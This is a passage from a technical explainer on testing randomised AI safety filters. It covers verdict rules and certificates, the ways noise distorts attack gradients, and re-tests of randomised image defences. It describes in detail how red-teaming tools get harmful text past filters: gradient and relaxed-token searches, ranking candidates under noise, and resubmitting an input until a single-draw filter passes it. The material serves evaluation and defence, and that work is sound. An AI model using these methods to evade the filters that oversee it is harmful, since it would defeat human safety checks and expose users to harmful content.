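# Testing and certifying randomised safety classifiers: misleading gradients, randomised smoothing and sampled-output certificates

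## What is a randomised safety classifier?

A safety classifier, or filter, is a model that reads text entering or leaving an AI system and either flags it as harmful or lets it pass. A randomised safety classifier uses random numbers, so its verdict on the same text can change from run to run. Some developers add the randomness on purpose, to defend against people who craft text to slip past the filter. In other systems, the randomness is a by-product of using a language model as the filter, since language models usually pick words at random, with more probable words picked more often.

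Randomness makes a safety classifier harder to test. A program that searches for texts the classifier misses may find none because the classifier is sound or because the randomness disrupted the search. Researchers have responded with better measurements of attack success and with certificates, which are proofs that a verdict or a failure rate stays within a bound under stated conditions.

### Filters, scores and thresholds

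An input filter reads the user's prompt before the main model answers it. An output filter reads the response before the user sees it. In *SoK*, a survey of these safeguards, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call the two filters pre-processing and post-processing guardrails. One model can do both jobs. For example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) takes a prompt and, optionally, a response, and returns a label for each.

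Many filters give each text a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that appears more harmful. The operator picks a threshold, τ, and the filter flags every text that scores τ or more. Suppose an input filter screens 1,000 messages, of which 20 are harmful. At τ = 0.5, it flags 16 of the harmful messages and 49 of the 980 benign ones. The 4 harmful messages it misses are false negatives (a rate of 20%), and the 49 benign messages it flags are false positives (5%). If the operator raises τ to 0.8, the filter might flag only 5 benign messages but miss 10 harmful ones. Because the same model can have such different error rates, an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

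Current systems miss harmful texts and flag benign ones at noticeable rates. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, gave six judge models 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones that resemble them. Without any attack, the judges flagged 79–89% of the harmful requests and 9–27% of the benign ones. Operators often want far fewer false alarms, but achieving this can mean missing many more harmful texts. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, set the threshold so that only 1% of benign texts triggered a flag. A small single-pass classifier then caught 44.8% of harmful texts, and a guard that writes out its reasoning before deciding caught 10.1%. The reasoning guard's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to place a strict threshold.

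### Where the randomness comes from

The deliberate kind of randomness alters the text before the classifier scores it. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies defences that mask (blank out) random tokens, which are words or pieces of words, swap tokens for random others, or swap individual characters. A filter that masks might receive "How do I reset my router" and score "How do ___ reset my ___". The rule for these changes, such as "mask each token with probability β", is called the noise kernel. The hope is that the random changes will disrupt a carefully tuned attack but leave the plain meaning of a harmful request intact.

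A filter built on a language model can be random without any such noise. The model writes one token at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every possible token, from which the software draws one. The temperature setting controls how often the software draws less likely tokens; at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely one. Guard models that reason before they answer draw many more tokens than models that emit a single label, so their output has more chances to vary. One example is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the model reasons through a written policy in one channel and then gives its classification in another, which can be as short as a single 0 or 1. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives accuracy figures for the models but no sampling settings,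 so an operator who wants to know how repeatable the verdicts are has to run the same texts several times. NVIDIA's *Deploy Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* describes a model whose operator can switch written reasoning on for a slower verdict with a sampled explanation, or off for a fast label.

When researchers re-ran such models on ordinary text, a modest share of the verdicts changed. Na re-sampled a guard's reasoning and found that the final verdict, taken by majority vote over several samples, changed on 5.08% of inputs. A second paper, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), did the same for a guard that also reads images and found rates of 2.5% for text and 7.8% for images. Li and colleagues resubmitted each unattacked case twice to five general-purpose language models acting as judges, and 4.0–8.6% of the verdicts changed. Llama Guard 3, a dedicated classifier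 from Meta, never changed its answer on the phishing emails in that test.

Temperature 0 does not guarantee a fixed verdict. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two answers to each of 50 questions, ten times each, at temperature 0. The mean flip rate was 6.4%, and all the flips occurred on 10 of the 50 questions. The model was judging quality rather than safety, but the mechanics are the same. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of guard models, found that the standard deviation of accuracy never exceeded 0.0074 over five runs, mostly at temperature 0. Individual verdicts could still have flipped, because accuracy stays the same when as many verdicts change from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

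For adversarial testing, the fact that verdict flips are concentrated on a few items probably matters more than the average flip rate. An attack tool pushes texts towards the filter's threshold, where verdicts probably flip most often. Flip rates on ordinary benchmark text therefore likely understate the randomness the tool encounters.

A deterministic filter that reads responses still receives random input, because the main model samples them. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The label differed between seeds for 12.6–23.6% of prompts at temperature 1.0, depending on the model, and for 4.9–12.0% at temperature 0. Some of this variation comes from noise in the labelling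 model rather than from the responses. Instability also varied by topic, affecting 89.3% of the 112 requests for copyrighted text but none of the 15 about self-harm. The same prompt can produce a response worth blocking on one run and a refusal on the next, so testing an output filter on one response per prompt covers only one of the responses it may have to judge for that prompt.

### From draws to a verdict

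One run of a randomised classifier with fresh random numbers is a draw. To describe what the classifier does over many draws, let x be the text, z a randomly altered copy of it, and f(z) the score that the underlying model gives to the copy. The smoothed score is the average of f over the noise:

g(x) = E[f(z)] = Σ p(z | x) f(z)

Here p(z | x) is the probability that the noise kernel turns x into z, and the sum runs over all possible copies. Chen and colleagues write p_A for the value of g on the unattacked text. The same definition fits a reasoning guard if z is the text plus one sampled chain of reasoning.

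Operators and testers usually can't compute g exactly, because even a 20-token message has 2²⁰ masked versions, more than a million. They estimate g from a sample instead. With 100 independent draws, the standard error of the estimate is at most 0.05.

An operator can turn draws into a verdict in several ways:

- **One draw.** Score a single copy and flag the text if f(z) ≥ τ.
- **Majority vote.** Score n copies and flag the text if more than half of them reach τ.
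- **Average.** Score n copies and flag the text if their mean reaches τ. As n grows, this settles into the fixed rule g(x) ≥ τ.

These rules give different classifiers even with the same model, noise and threshold. Two invented texts illustrate this with τ = 0.5. Text A scores 0.55 in 60% of draws and 0.05 in the rest, so its smoothed score is 0.35. Text B scores 0.95 in 40% of draws and 0.45 in the rest, so its smoothed score is 0.65.

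| Rule | Chance of flagging A | Chance of flagging B |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | 60% | 40% |
| Majority of 5 draws | 68% | 32% |
| Average of 5 draws | 8% | 92% |
| Majority, unlimited draws | 100% | 0% |
| Average, unlimited draws | 0% | 100% |

Unlike the vote, the average takes into account how far each score lies from the threshold. This difference shrinks if f returns only 0 or 1. Then g(x) is the probability of a flag on one draw, and comparing the average with 0.5 is the same as taking a majority vote when the number of draws is odd. Any other τ sets the fraction of draws that must return a flag. For example, with five draws and τ = 0.2, one flag is enough.

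A test result therefore depends on the decision rule as well as the model. If f returns only 0 or 1 and g(x) = 0.9, the averaging filter with many draws and τ = 0.5 will almost never pass the text. The one-draw filter will pass it one time in ten, and a user who can resubmit the text gets more chances.

### How testers look for failures

The gradient of a function with many numerical inputs is a list of slopes, one for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when only that input moves slightly. A language model turns every token into a list of numbers, so a tester with access to the model's internals can compute the gradient of the harm score with respect to those numbers. If one entry is −2, raising the corresponding number by 0.01 lowers the score by about 0.02. The gradient is only a rough guide to which words to change, because there may be no token that matches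 the shifted numbers. With a randomised filter, the gradient also changes from one random draw to the next, which can mislead a tool that follows it.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures, and automated red-teaming uses software to search for them. The software proposes altered texts, runs them through the system, measures how close each came to getting past it, and uses the results to choose what to try next. Some of the tools in Wang and colleagues' survey follow gradients, some use random or evolutionary search, and others have a second language model rewrite the text based on the target's replies. All of them depend on feedback, which becomes noisy when the system's verdict is noisy.

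The usual result of such a test is an attack success rate, the share of harmful test cases that get past the safeguard. Wang and colleagues count a success only if the filter allows the exchange and the model's response is harmful. They report separately how many attacks pass the filter, whether or not the response is harmful. If 30 of 100 attacked prompts pass an input filter, and the main model refuses 20 of those and responds harmfully to the other 10, the filter's pass rate is 30% and the attack success rate is 10%. Because the model's response is sampled, they express the attacker's goal as a probability over responses, even when the filter is deterministic.

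Results also depend on what the tester knows. In a white-box test, the tester knows the model, the defence and the distribution of its noise, but not the random numbers themselves. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) sets out a formal game for image classifiers in which the classifier uses fresh randomness to classify each submitted sample, so the tester's success rate is itself a random variable. A black-box tester has only public information and the system's outputs. A grey-box tester knows more than that but less than a white-box tester, and might know the original classifier but not the defence around it. White-box knowledge is a realistic assumption for a filter such as gpt-oss-safeguard, whose weights anyone can download.

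A white-box attacker knows more about a filter than a black-box attacker does, so the filter should look no more robust in a white-box test than in a black-box one. Randomness can reverse this in practice, because a white-box attack that relies on gradients may do worse than a black-box search that doesn't use them. This is one symptom of gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless without removing the inputs that fool the filter.

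### Upper and lower bounds on robustness

Worst-case robustness is the share of harmful test cases for which no permitted change to the text gets it past the filter. Testers can rarely compute this number for realistic models, but they can find upper and lower bounds on it.

An attack gives an upper bound on robustness. If a tester gets 30 of 100 harmful texts past the filter, robustness is at most 70%. The other 70 texts may be safe, or the tester may have missed a way to get some of them through. A stronger attack can only lower this bound.

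Certificates give a lower bound on robustness. For a smoothed filter, Chen and colleagues ask how low g could fall if an attacker changed up to d tokens in any way. If that minimum is at least τ, the text has a certificate for d changes. When a proof covers 45 of the 100 texts, robustness is at least 45%, and since the attack broke 30 others, 25 texts remain undecided. The proof uses only p_A and the noise kernel, so it has to hold for the most fragile model that would produce the same p_A. The real model may be less fragile, so a text without a certificate may still be robust.

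A certificate of this kind also applies to the average over draws, so an operator who uses a single draw with 0-or-1 verdicts and τ = 0.5 could have a valid certificate for a text that still passes on up to half of all draws.

Chen and colleagues show how wide the gap between the bounds can be. They ran one white-box attack on 50 harmful prompts and three models behind a range of safeguards. Under attack, models with deterministic safeguards refused 0–2% of the prompts, and those with randomised safeguards refused 62–88%. They argue that the higher figures are a loose upper bound because the attack could add 20 tokens, enough to change what the whole request appears to ask for. This is plausible but not demonstrated, since the experiment did not produce the texts that the search supposedly missed. Their certificates do not settle the matter either. For a GPT-4o detector with random token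 substitution, the proof covers an average of 2.02 changed tokens, while the attack could add 20.

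## How does sampling distort the gradient?

A gradient-based tool needs the gradient of the smoothed score g, but a single draw gives only the gradient for one set of random numbers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called gradients that vary with the defence's random numbers "stochastic gradients". They used "shattered gradients" for gradients that are missing or wrong, for example because a step in the system has no usable derivative. Randomised text filters can have both faults. Averaging over more draws removes only some of the resulting errors, so a tester has to know which kind is present.

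### Noise in a single draw

Let t stand for one random change to the text, such as masking the third and seventh tokens, so that the altered copy is z = t(x). Suppose that the choice of t does not depend on the text, and that the score f varies smoothly with the numbers that represent each token. Then the gradient of the average, written with the symbol ∇, is the average of the gradients:

∇g(x) = ∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

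A gradient from one random draw is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but any single one can be badly wrong. The standard remedy is to average the gradients from many draws, a method usually called expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye and colleagues used it to test randomised image classifiers.

The number of draws needed for a reliable gradient estimate depends on how large the noise is relative to the gradient. Suppose one entry of the true gradient is 0.1 and single-draw estimates of it have a standard deviation of 1. The average of n estimates has a standard deviation of 1/√n. Under a normal approximation, its sign is right with probability Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With one draw, the sign is right 54% of the time.

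The last column of the table below extends the example to a gradient with 1,000 such entries and independent noise. It gives the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient. A small step along the estimate would make this fraction of the progress that a step of the same size along the true gradient would make.

| Draws averaged | Chance that an entry's sign is right | Cosine with the true gradient |
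|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 0.10 |
| 25 | 69% | 0.45 |
| 100 | 84% | 0.71 |
| 400 | 98% | 0.89 |

The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as much computing.

A search also does some averaging without being designed to, because the errors in its many small steps partly cancel. If each of 1,000 steps has a 54% chance of going the right way, the search moves a net 80 steps in that direction on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found that this averaging was enough to defeat most of the randomised image defences they re-tested. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random samples at each step, helped only against defences with a lot of randomness.

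### Bias from a curved loss

Many search tools minimise a loss, a number that falls as the text gets closer to the tester's goal, instead of working on the filter's score directly. They often use the log loss, −log q, where q is the probability that the filter passes the text. This loss is steep when q is near 0 and fairly flat when q is near 1. Because of this curve, averaging the losses over several draws gives a different result from averaging the draws first and then taking the loss.

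If a text has a 0.99 probability of passing in draw A and a 0.01 probability in draw B, and the draws are equally likely, its average probability is 0.5. The loss of the average is 0.69, while the average of the losses is 2.31. The gradients differ even more because the slope of −log q is −1/q. The average of the losses weights draw B's gradient by 100 and draw A's by 1.01, while the loss of the average weights both equally.

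A tool that minimises the averaged loss can therefore make the text less likely to pass. Suppose a change of wording raises the probability of passing from 0.01 to 0.05 in draw B but lowers it from 0.99 to 0.60 in draw A. The average probability falls from 0.50 to 0.325, but the averaged loss improves from 2.31 to 1.75. More draws would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the averaged loss, which is the wrong quantity to minimise.

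Salman, Yang and colleagues explained this distinction in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) for image classifiers smoothed with Gaussian noise, which adds a normally distributed random number to every pixel. Earlier researchers had found attacks on the averaged loss ineffective. Salman and colleagues instead averaged the scores before taking the logarithm. This estimate is still biased with a finite number of draws, but the bias shrinks with more draws. In the example of draws A and B, the estimated loss is on average 1.6 too high with one draw and about 0.005 too high with 100.

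Another solution is to leave out the logarithm. Salman and colleagues point out that this doesn't change which text has the highest average probability of passing. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, add that for a linear loss, averaging the gradients gives exactly the gradient for the average prediction.

Two evaluations can both report an EOT test but follow different gradients, because papers define EOT differently. Athalye and colleagues define it on the classifier's output, where averaging the gradients is exact. Gao and colleagues write it as an average of loss gradients. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, note that swapping the average and the loss is not exact for cross-entropy (the log loss used here), and that the 2018 paper does not discuss this.

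### Verdicts and masks that give no gradient

If the classifier returns only "flag" or "pass", its output jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else. Suppose a filter adds normal noise with standard deviation 1 to a number x and flags the input if the sum is above zero. At x = 0 it flags half the time, and the probability of a flag rises by about 0.4 per unit of x. But the slope is zero in almost every draw, so the averaged gradient is also zero, no matter how many draws go into it. The rule that the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients fails here because the classifier's output jumps.

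Testers usually avoid this problem by using the score that determines the verdict. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) says that a smoothed classifier built from hard votes is practically non-differentiable once its votes are sampled, and reports that Salman and colleagues attacked the average of the soft scores instead. A white-box tester can often do the same with a text filter, because the label usually comes from a probability inside the model. However, the average and the vote can disagree, as in the earlier table of decision rules.

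Other steps in a filter can also block the gradient. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) proposes non-differentiable transformations as a defence because EOT requires differentiable ones. Athalye and colleagues had already described a way round such steps. The tester runs the step normally to get the score, then computes the gradient as if the step were a similar smooth function. The resulting gradient is approximate, and averaging cannot remove the error this substitution introduces.

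Masking causes a milder version of the problem. A masked token has no influence on the score in that draw, so its slope is zero. These zeros belong in the average, but they make it noisier. Suppose the filter masks each token with probability β and the slope is always the same when the token is visible. The standard deviation of the single-draw slope, divided by its mean, is then √(β/(1−β)), which is 3 at β = 0.9. An average over 100 draws therefore still has a typical error of 30% from masking alone. With only 10 draws, there is a 35% chance that a given token is masked every time, which makes its estimated slope zero even if it strongly affects the score.

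Filters that reason before they answer lose part of the gradient in a less obvious way. Such a model samples a chain of reasoning c with probability p(c | x) and then gives a score f(x, c). Changing the text can change the score that follows a given chain, and it can also change which chains are likely. The full gradient includes both effects:

∇g(x) = E[∇f(x, c)] + E[f(x, c) ∇log p(c | x)]

If a tester treats each sampled chain as fixed text and averages the ordinary gradients, the result is only E[∇f(x, c)], which omits how the input affects the probability of each chain. When the final label depends almost entirely on the reasoning, this average is close to zero and the filter appears insensitive to wording, even though a small edit could make a harmless-sounding chain much more likely. The same omission occurs when a tester searches for prompts and the output filter reads a response sampled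 from the main model.

### Differentiating through sampled text

The score-function estimator is one of two common ways to recover the missing part of the gradient. It samples a chain or a token, multiplies the resulting score by ∇log p, and averages the products. It never differentiates the score, so it works on yes-or-no verdicts. It is unbiased but has high variance.

Suppose a tool picks token U with probability θ and token V otherwise. If the filter's score is 0.9 with U and 0.8 with V, the expected score rises by 0.1 per unit of θ. At θ = 0.5, the score-function estimate of this slope is 1.8 when the tool draws U and −1.6 when it draws V. The mean is the correct 0.1, but the standard deviation is 1.7. Subtracting a constant from the score before computing the estimate leaves the mean unchanged and can greatly reduce the noise. In this example, subtracting 0.85 removes it completely.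 If the filter instead returns only a flag or a pass, with flag probabilities of 0.9 for U and 0.8 for V, the standard deviation after the same subtraction is still 0.71, about seven times the slope.

Salman and colleagues tried an estimator of this type on smoothed image classifiers, multiplying each noise sample by the score it produced. The estimator had theoretical advantages, including that it could attack hard verdicts directly, but they found the attack weak and suspected high variance was the reason.

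The Gumbel-softmax relaxation takes the opposite approach and replaces the choice of a single token with a weighted mixture of tokens. If token i has probability π_i, its weight is

w_i = exp((log π_i + G_i)/λ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + G_j)/λ)

where each G is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution and λ controls how concentrated the weights are. The model reads the corresponding mixture of the tokens' numerical representations. Every step is smooth, so a tester can compute ordinary gradients all the way through.

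This usually has much less variance than the score-function estimator, but it is biased because a mixture of tokens is not a text. A filter might give either of two words a score of 0.9 but give a half-and-half mixture of them 0.3, because the mixture is unlike anything in its training data. The gradient would then lead towards the mixture, which nobody can type. Lowering λ brings the mixture closer to a real token and reduces the bias, but makes the gradients more erratic.

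Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, used this relaxation to search for prompts that would make LaMDA, a Google language model, produce unsafe responses. A 2-billion-parameter version served as both the model under test and the safety classifier. They relaxed the prompt and each token of the response, which let the gradient of the safety score pass back through the classifier and the model to the prompt. Both models' weights stayed fixed. The researchers then converted each relaxed prompt into ordinary tokens, generated a response without random sampling, and used a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier to judge it.

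The researchers collected 200 prompts with each method and counted the distinct ones that drew an unsafe response. When the judge read both prompt and response, the basic gradient method succeeded with 33% of its prompts, a variant that also favoured natural-sounding prompts with 86%, and a reinforcement learning method, included for comparison, with 11%. This kind of reinforcement learning uses the safety score's value, not its gradient, and usually relies on score-function estimates.

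Much of the basic method's lead came from the judge's reaction to the prompt, since the basic method and reinforcement learning tied at 12% when the judge read only the response. The fairest comparison is with a gradient variant that, like the reinforcement-learning method, trained a language model to write the prompts. It succeeded 19% of the time, against 12% for reinforcement learning. Two of the researchers rated the coherence of the reinforcement-learning prompts at 5 out of 5 on average, and that of the gradient methods' prompts between 1.35 and 2.89. Wichers and colleagues did not measure the bias or variance of either method's gradients, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the estimator. The experiment does show that relaxed gradients can find real failures, at least when the tester has the weights of both models.

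### From a gradient to a choice of token

Even a perfect gradient does not determine exactly which token to use, because it predicts the effect of tiny changes and replacing one token with another is a large change. Suppose the filter's score along the line from the current token to a candidate is 0.9 − 2t + 4t², with the current token at t = 0 and the candidate at t = 0.5. The slope at t = 0 is −2, which predicts that the replacement will lower the score by 1.0. The candidate's actual score is 0.9, the same as the current token's.

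Relaxed prompts have a related problem when the tester converts them back into text. If a position holds 55% of one token and 45% of another, keeping only the more likely token discards nearly half of what the search optimised at that position, so the resulting text may score quite differently. Wichers and colleagues note that most of the weight usually falls on one token, which limits the damage. They do not report success rates for the relaxed prompts, so the size of the loss is unknown.

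These errors also affect tests of deterministic filters, and averaging over more draws does not reduce them. A tool can compensate by using the gradient only to suggest replacements, then running the filter on the actual texts to see which works best, although those runs are also noisy when the filter is randomised.

### Noisy ranking

Suppose a search tool runs 512 candidate texts through the filter once each, and each text has a 0.1 probability of passing. About 51 will pass, but they are no better than the rest, and each still has only a 0.1 probability of passing a second run. Every search tool has this problem, whether or not it follows gradients, because it must decide which candidates to keep.

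Noise can also hide a good candidate. If one of the 512 texts passes with probability 0.9, it will probably be among the 52 or so that pass. A tool that picks one of those at random will choose it less than 2% of the time. Running each of them four more times and keeping only those that pass every time would eliminate nearly all the weak texts and keep the strong one about two times in three. This would take roughly 200 extra runs.

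When the filter returns a score, choosing the lowest of many noisy scores makes a search look more successful than it is. Suppose all 512 texts have a true smoothed score of 0.7 and single-draw scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the 512 single-draw scores will typically be about 0.4, so with a threshold of 0.5, the tool would seem to have found a text that passes comfortably. If the tool averaged 100 draws for each text, the lowest average would be about 0.67.

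*Stochastic Security* (2020), a study of randomised image defences, concludes that testers should use enough draws to approximate the average score before they declare success. It reports that attacks typically used about 10 to 30. For a text that passes about half the time, the standard error of the estimated pass rate is 0.16 with 10 draws and 0.09 with 30. The recommendation suits a filter whose verdict is an average, but for a filter that uses one draw, a text that passes one time in ten is a real weakness. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, analyse an attacker who keeps resubmitting the same input. If draws are independent and the pass probability is 0.1, this attacker has a 65% chance of getting through within ten attempts.

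Some black-box tools estimate slopes by comparing the scores of two similar inputs. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.14, which is 14 times a true difference of 0.01. It takes 200 pairs of runs to average the noise down to 0.01. A white-box tester can give both inputs the same random numbers, which often cancels much of the noise, but a black-box tester cannot.

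*Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) argues that averaging does not work for tools of this kind, because it needs too many queries and the estimated gradients remain wrong when the models are highly non-linear. The point about queries is fair, but it concerns how many queries an attack needs, not whether inputs that fool the model exist. The point about non-linearity does not hold for the average score, because the mean difference between the scores of two inputs is an unbiased estimate of the difference in g, however non-linear f is.

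### When does averaging repair the gradient?

If noise is the only problem, the gradient averaged over many draws approaches the true gradient of g. For this to hold, the score must be smooth in every draw, the filter's random choices must not depend on the text, and any logarithm must be taken after the averaging. If any sampling does depend on the text, the tester must add the ∇log p part of the gradient or use a relaxation. A search that follows the true gradient can still get stuck, because the gradient only describes how g changes very close to the current text.

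Whether averaging is enough for a filter that uses fresh random numbers on every run is a matter of dispute. Däubener and Fischer studied what happens when a tester computes an attack with one set of draws and the classifier uses another. For a linear classifier, they proved that the attack fails exactly when its length is smaller than

r = m / (‖∇‖ cos α)

Here m is the margin by which the classifier prefers the correct answer, ‖∇‖ is the length of the margin's gradient, and α is the angle between the direction of the attack and the best direction for the draws used at test time. If α is 90° or more, no attack in that direction can succeed. Averaging over more draws reduces α, but even an infinite number would not bring it to zero, because the tester cannot predict which draws the classifier will use. Däubener and Fischer conclude that a tester can reduce the advantage that randomness gives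 the classifier but not eliminate it.

This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because their own calculations show that the expected value of ‖∇‖ cos α does not depend on how many draws the classifier uses. A perfectly averaged attack therefore lowers the expected margin as fast as any attack of the same length could. The remaining randomness makes the outcome vary from run to run, but it doesn't mean the tester followed the wrong gradient.

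Liu and Wei go further and regard EOT as a transfer attack, one developed on one system and used on another, because the tester optimises it against the average of many random draws but then uses it against a single draw. In image defences that use a generative model to redraw each image before classification, they found a correlation of only 0.17 between the EOT gradient and the gradient for the exact noise used at test time. Attack directions computed for two different sets of noise had a correlation of 0.08. Liu and Wei count robustness as genuine only if it holds when the tester knows the noise, and attribute the rest to gradient masking.

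This classification is debatable, because even a white-box tester does not normally know the random numbers. For example, a filter might have two equally likely draws that each miss some harmful texts, with no text getting past both. An attacker who must submit a text before the draw can then succeed at most half the time, even with perfect gradients, while a tester who knows the draw can succeed every time. The difference comes from the attacker's ignorance of the draw, not from a misleading gradient. A low correlation like the one Liu and Wei found could come from the same ignorance or from averaging over too few draws. They expect an EOT attack with many more draws to do better.

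Fixing the random numbers is still a useful way to diagnose a failed test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises testers to check that an attack succeeds against one fixed draw, and then to restore the randomness gradually. A fixed draw removes the noise and the averaging, so neither variance nor the bias of an averaged loss can cause a failure. If the attack still fails, the cause may be a missing gradient or a poor choice of tokens, or the filter may be robust in that draw.

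## What did re-tests of randomised image classifiers find?

Researchers built randomised defences for image classifiers years before anyone applied them to language-model filters, so image classification has the longest record of claims and re-tests. Testers usually change an image's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, then measure robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. Between 2018 and 2022, better attacks repeatedly lowered the published figures, sometimes to zero.

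### The 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as having white-box robustness, but none had certificates. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by a defence's design. Using new attacks, the researchers broke six of these seven completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, and their claims held up.

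Three of the broken defences relied on random numbers:

| Defence | What it randomises | Robust accuracy in the original test | Robust accuracy after the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Image size and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Crops, dropped pixels or replacement patches | Over 60% | 0% |
| Dhillon and colleagues | Which units inside the network are switched off | One-step attack only | 0% |

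Xie and colleagues had attacked their own defence using a small, fixed set of resizing patterns. The resulting images fooled the classifier on those patterns but often failed on new ones. Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging gradients over random draws, and it succeeded even when they required the classifier to be wrong in all ten of ten runs.

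Dhillon and colleagues had taken a single step along a gradient computed from a single random draw, and such a gradient is mostly noise. An attack that took many steps and averaged ten draws at each one cut robust accuracy to 9% at about half the standard limit on pixel changes and to 0% at the full limit. The two strongest defences from Guo and colleagues also used random transformations with no usable derivative, so breaking them took both averaging and a smooth substitute for the missing gradient.

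### BaRT and the wrong gradient

Some developers responded by adding more randomness. In 2019, Raff and colleagues published Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which draws from a large set of image changes, such as blurring, added noise and JPEG compression, and applies them in random order at random strengths. They reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences. Their tests took account of the lessons of 2018. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the tests combined averaged gradients with substitutes for the missing ones.

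Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, traced the overestimate to those substitutes. Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and followed that network's gradient. BaRT's code was not public, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class image dataset. The table shows robust accuracy with each kind of gradient.

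| Gradient used by the attack | Full BaRT | Only transformations with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained imitations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| As if each transformation did nothing | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients wherever available | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The attack worked better when it ignored the transformations than when it used networks to imitate them. This was partly because each output pixel in those networks could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while cropping can move a pixel much further in an image 224 pixels wide. The networks had also been trained on unaltered images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already changed. Because the gradient passes through several transformations in turn, one bad imitation can make the whole gradient inaccurate.

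### Reducing the noise

Sitawarin and colleagues then built their own defence from transformations with exact gradients and tuned it to be as robust as possible. A standard attack with averaged gradients reduced its accuracy on Imagenette from 89.0% to 70.8%. Their new attack reduced it to 6.3%.

The new attack was stronger because it averaged the classifier's raw scores before computing the loss, gave more weight to the parts of the gradient that tend to carry over from one network to another, and used momentum, which carries information from earlier steps into the current one. The stronger attacks had less variable gradients, which Sitawarin and colleagues suggest explains the attacks' success.

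The first change also altered the loss that the attack was maximising, so lower variance can't fully explain its effect. Momentum is a cleaner test because it doesn't change the loss. Adding only momentum to the standard attack lowered robust accuracy to 23%, while the other two changes without momentum lowered it to 51%. Step-to-step noise therefore probably explains much of the original overestimate.

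AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks designed for deterministic classifiers, did worse than the standard attack and left accuracy at 85.5%. Its mode for randomised classifiers left accuracy at 88.6%, almost the same as with no attack. AutoAttack usually stops attacking an image after the first wrong answer, but with a randomised classifier that answer may be due to chance.

The overestimate was far lower on CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images. The new attack reduced robust accuracy there only from 33.8% to 29.9%. A deterministic classifier with adversarial training had higher robust accuracy than the randomised defence on both datasets, at 37.1% on Imagenette and 45.3% on CIFAR-10.

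### Is averaging always needed?

Gao and colleagues challenged the usual explanation for the 2018 results, that averaging had supplied the correct gradient. They re-ran attacks on five randomised defences that other researchers had broken with averaged gradients, including the three in the first table. They used one draw per step instead of an average, and the attacks still succeeded on 96.1–100% of images. Against the defence by Xie and colleagues, the attack succeeded with 200 gradient computations, compared with 30,000 for the averaged attack.

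Errors partly cancel over many small steps, as the previous section explained. The original tests did not allow this, because Xie and colleagues reused a fixed set of patterns and Dhillon and colleagues took only one step. A standard attack with fresh draws and enough steps would probably have exposed the weakness of both defences.

Averaging did help when there was more noise. Gao and colleagues added heavy Gaussian noise to ImageNet images and tried to make the classifier give a specific wrong label. With 1,000 gradient computations per image, an attack that averaged ten draws at each of 100 steps succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for an attack that took 1,000 steps with one draw each. This fits the BaRT re-test, where a heavily randomised defence looked much more robust until the attack reduced its noise. Neither result shows that a randomised classifier is safe from an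 attack without averaging.

### Robustness and invariance

More randomness makes an attack harder, but it also makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. Developers usually recover the lost accuracy by training the classifier on randomly altered images until it gives them the same labels as the originals. Gao and colleagues call this invariance. They argue that it undoes the defence, because a classifier that gives the same answer with and without the random changes is as easy to fool as one that uses no randomness.

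They prove this in a simple setting. Inputs are single numbers from two equally common classes, normally distributed around −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier goes by the sign. An attacker can shift each number by up to ε. Among inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, the share that survive is

Φ(1 − ε) / Φ(1)

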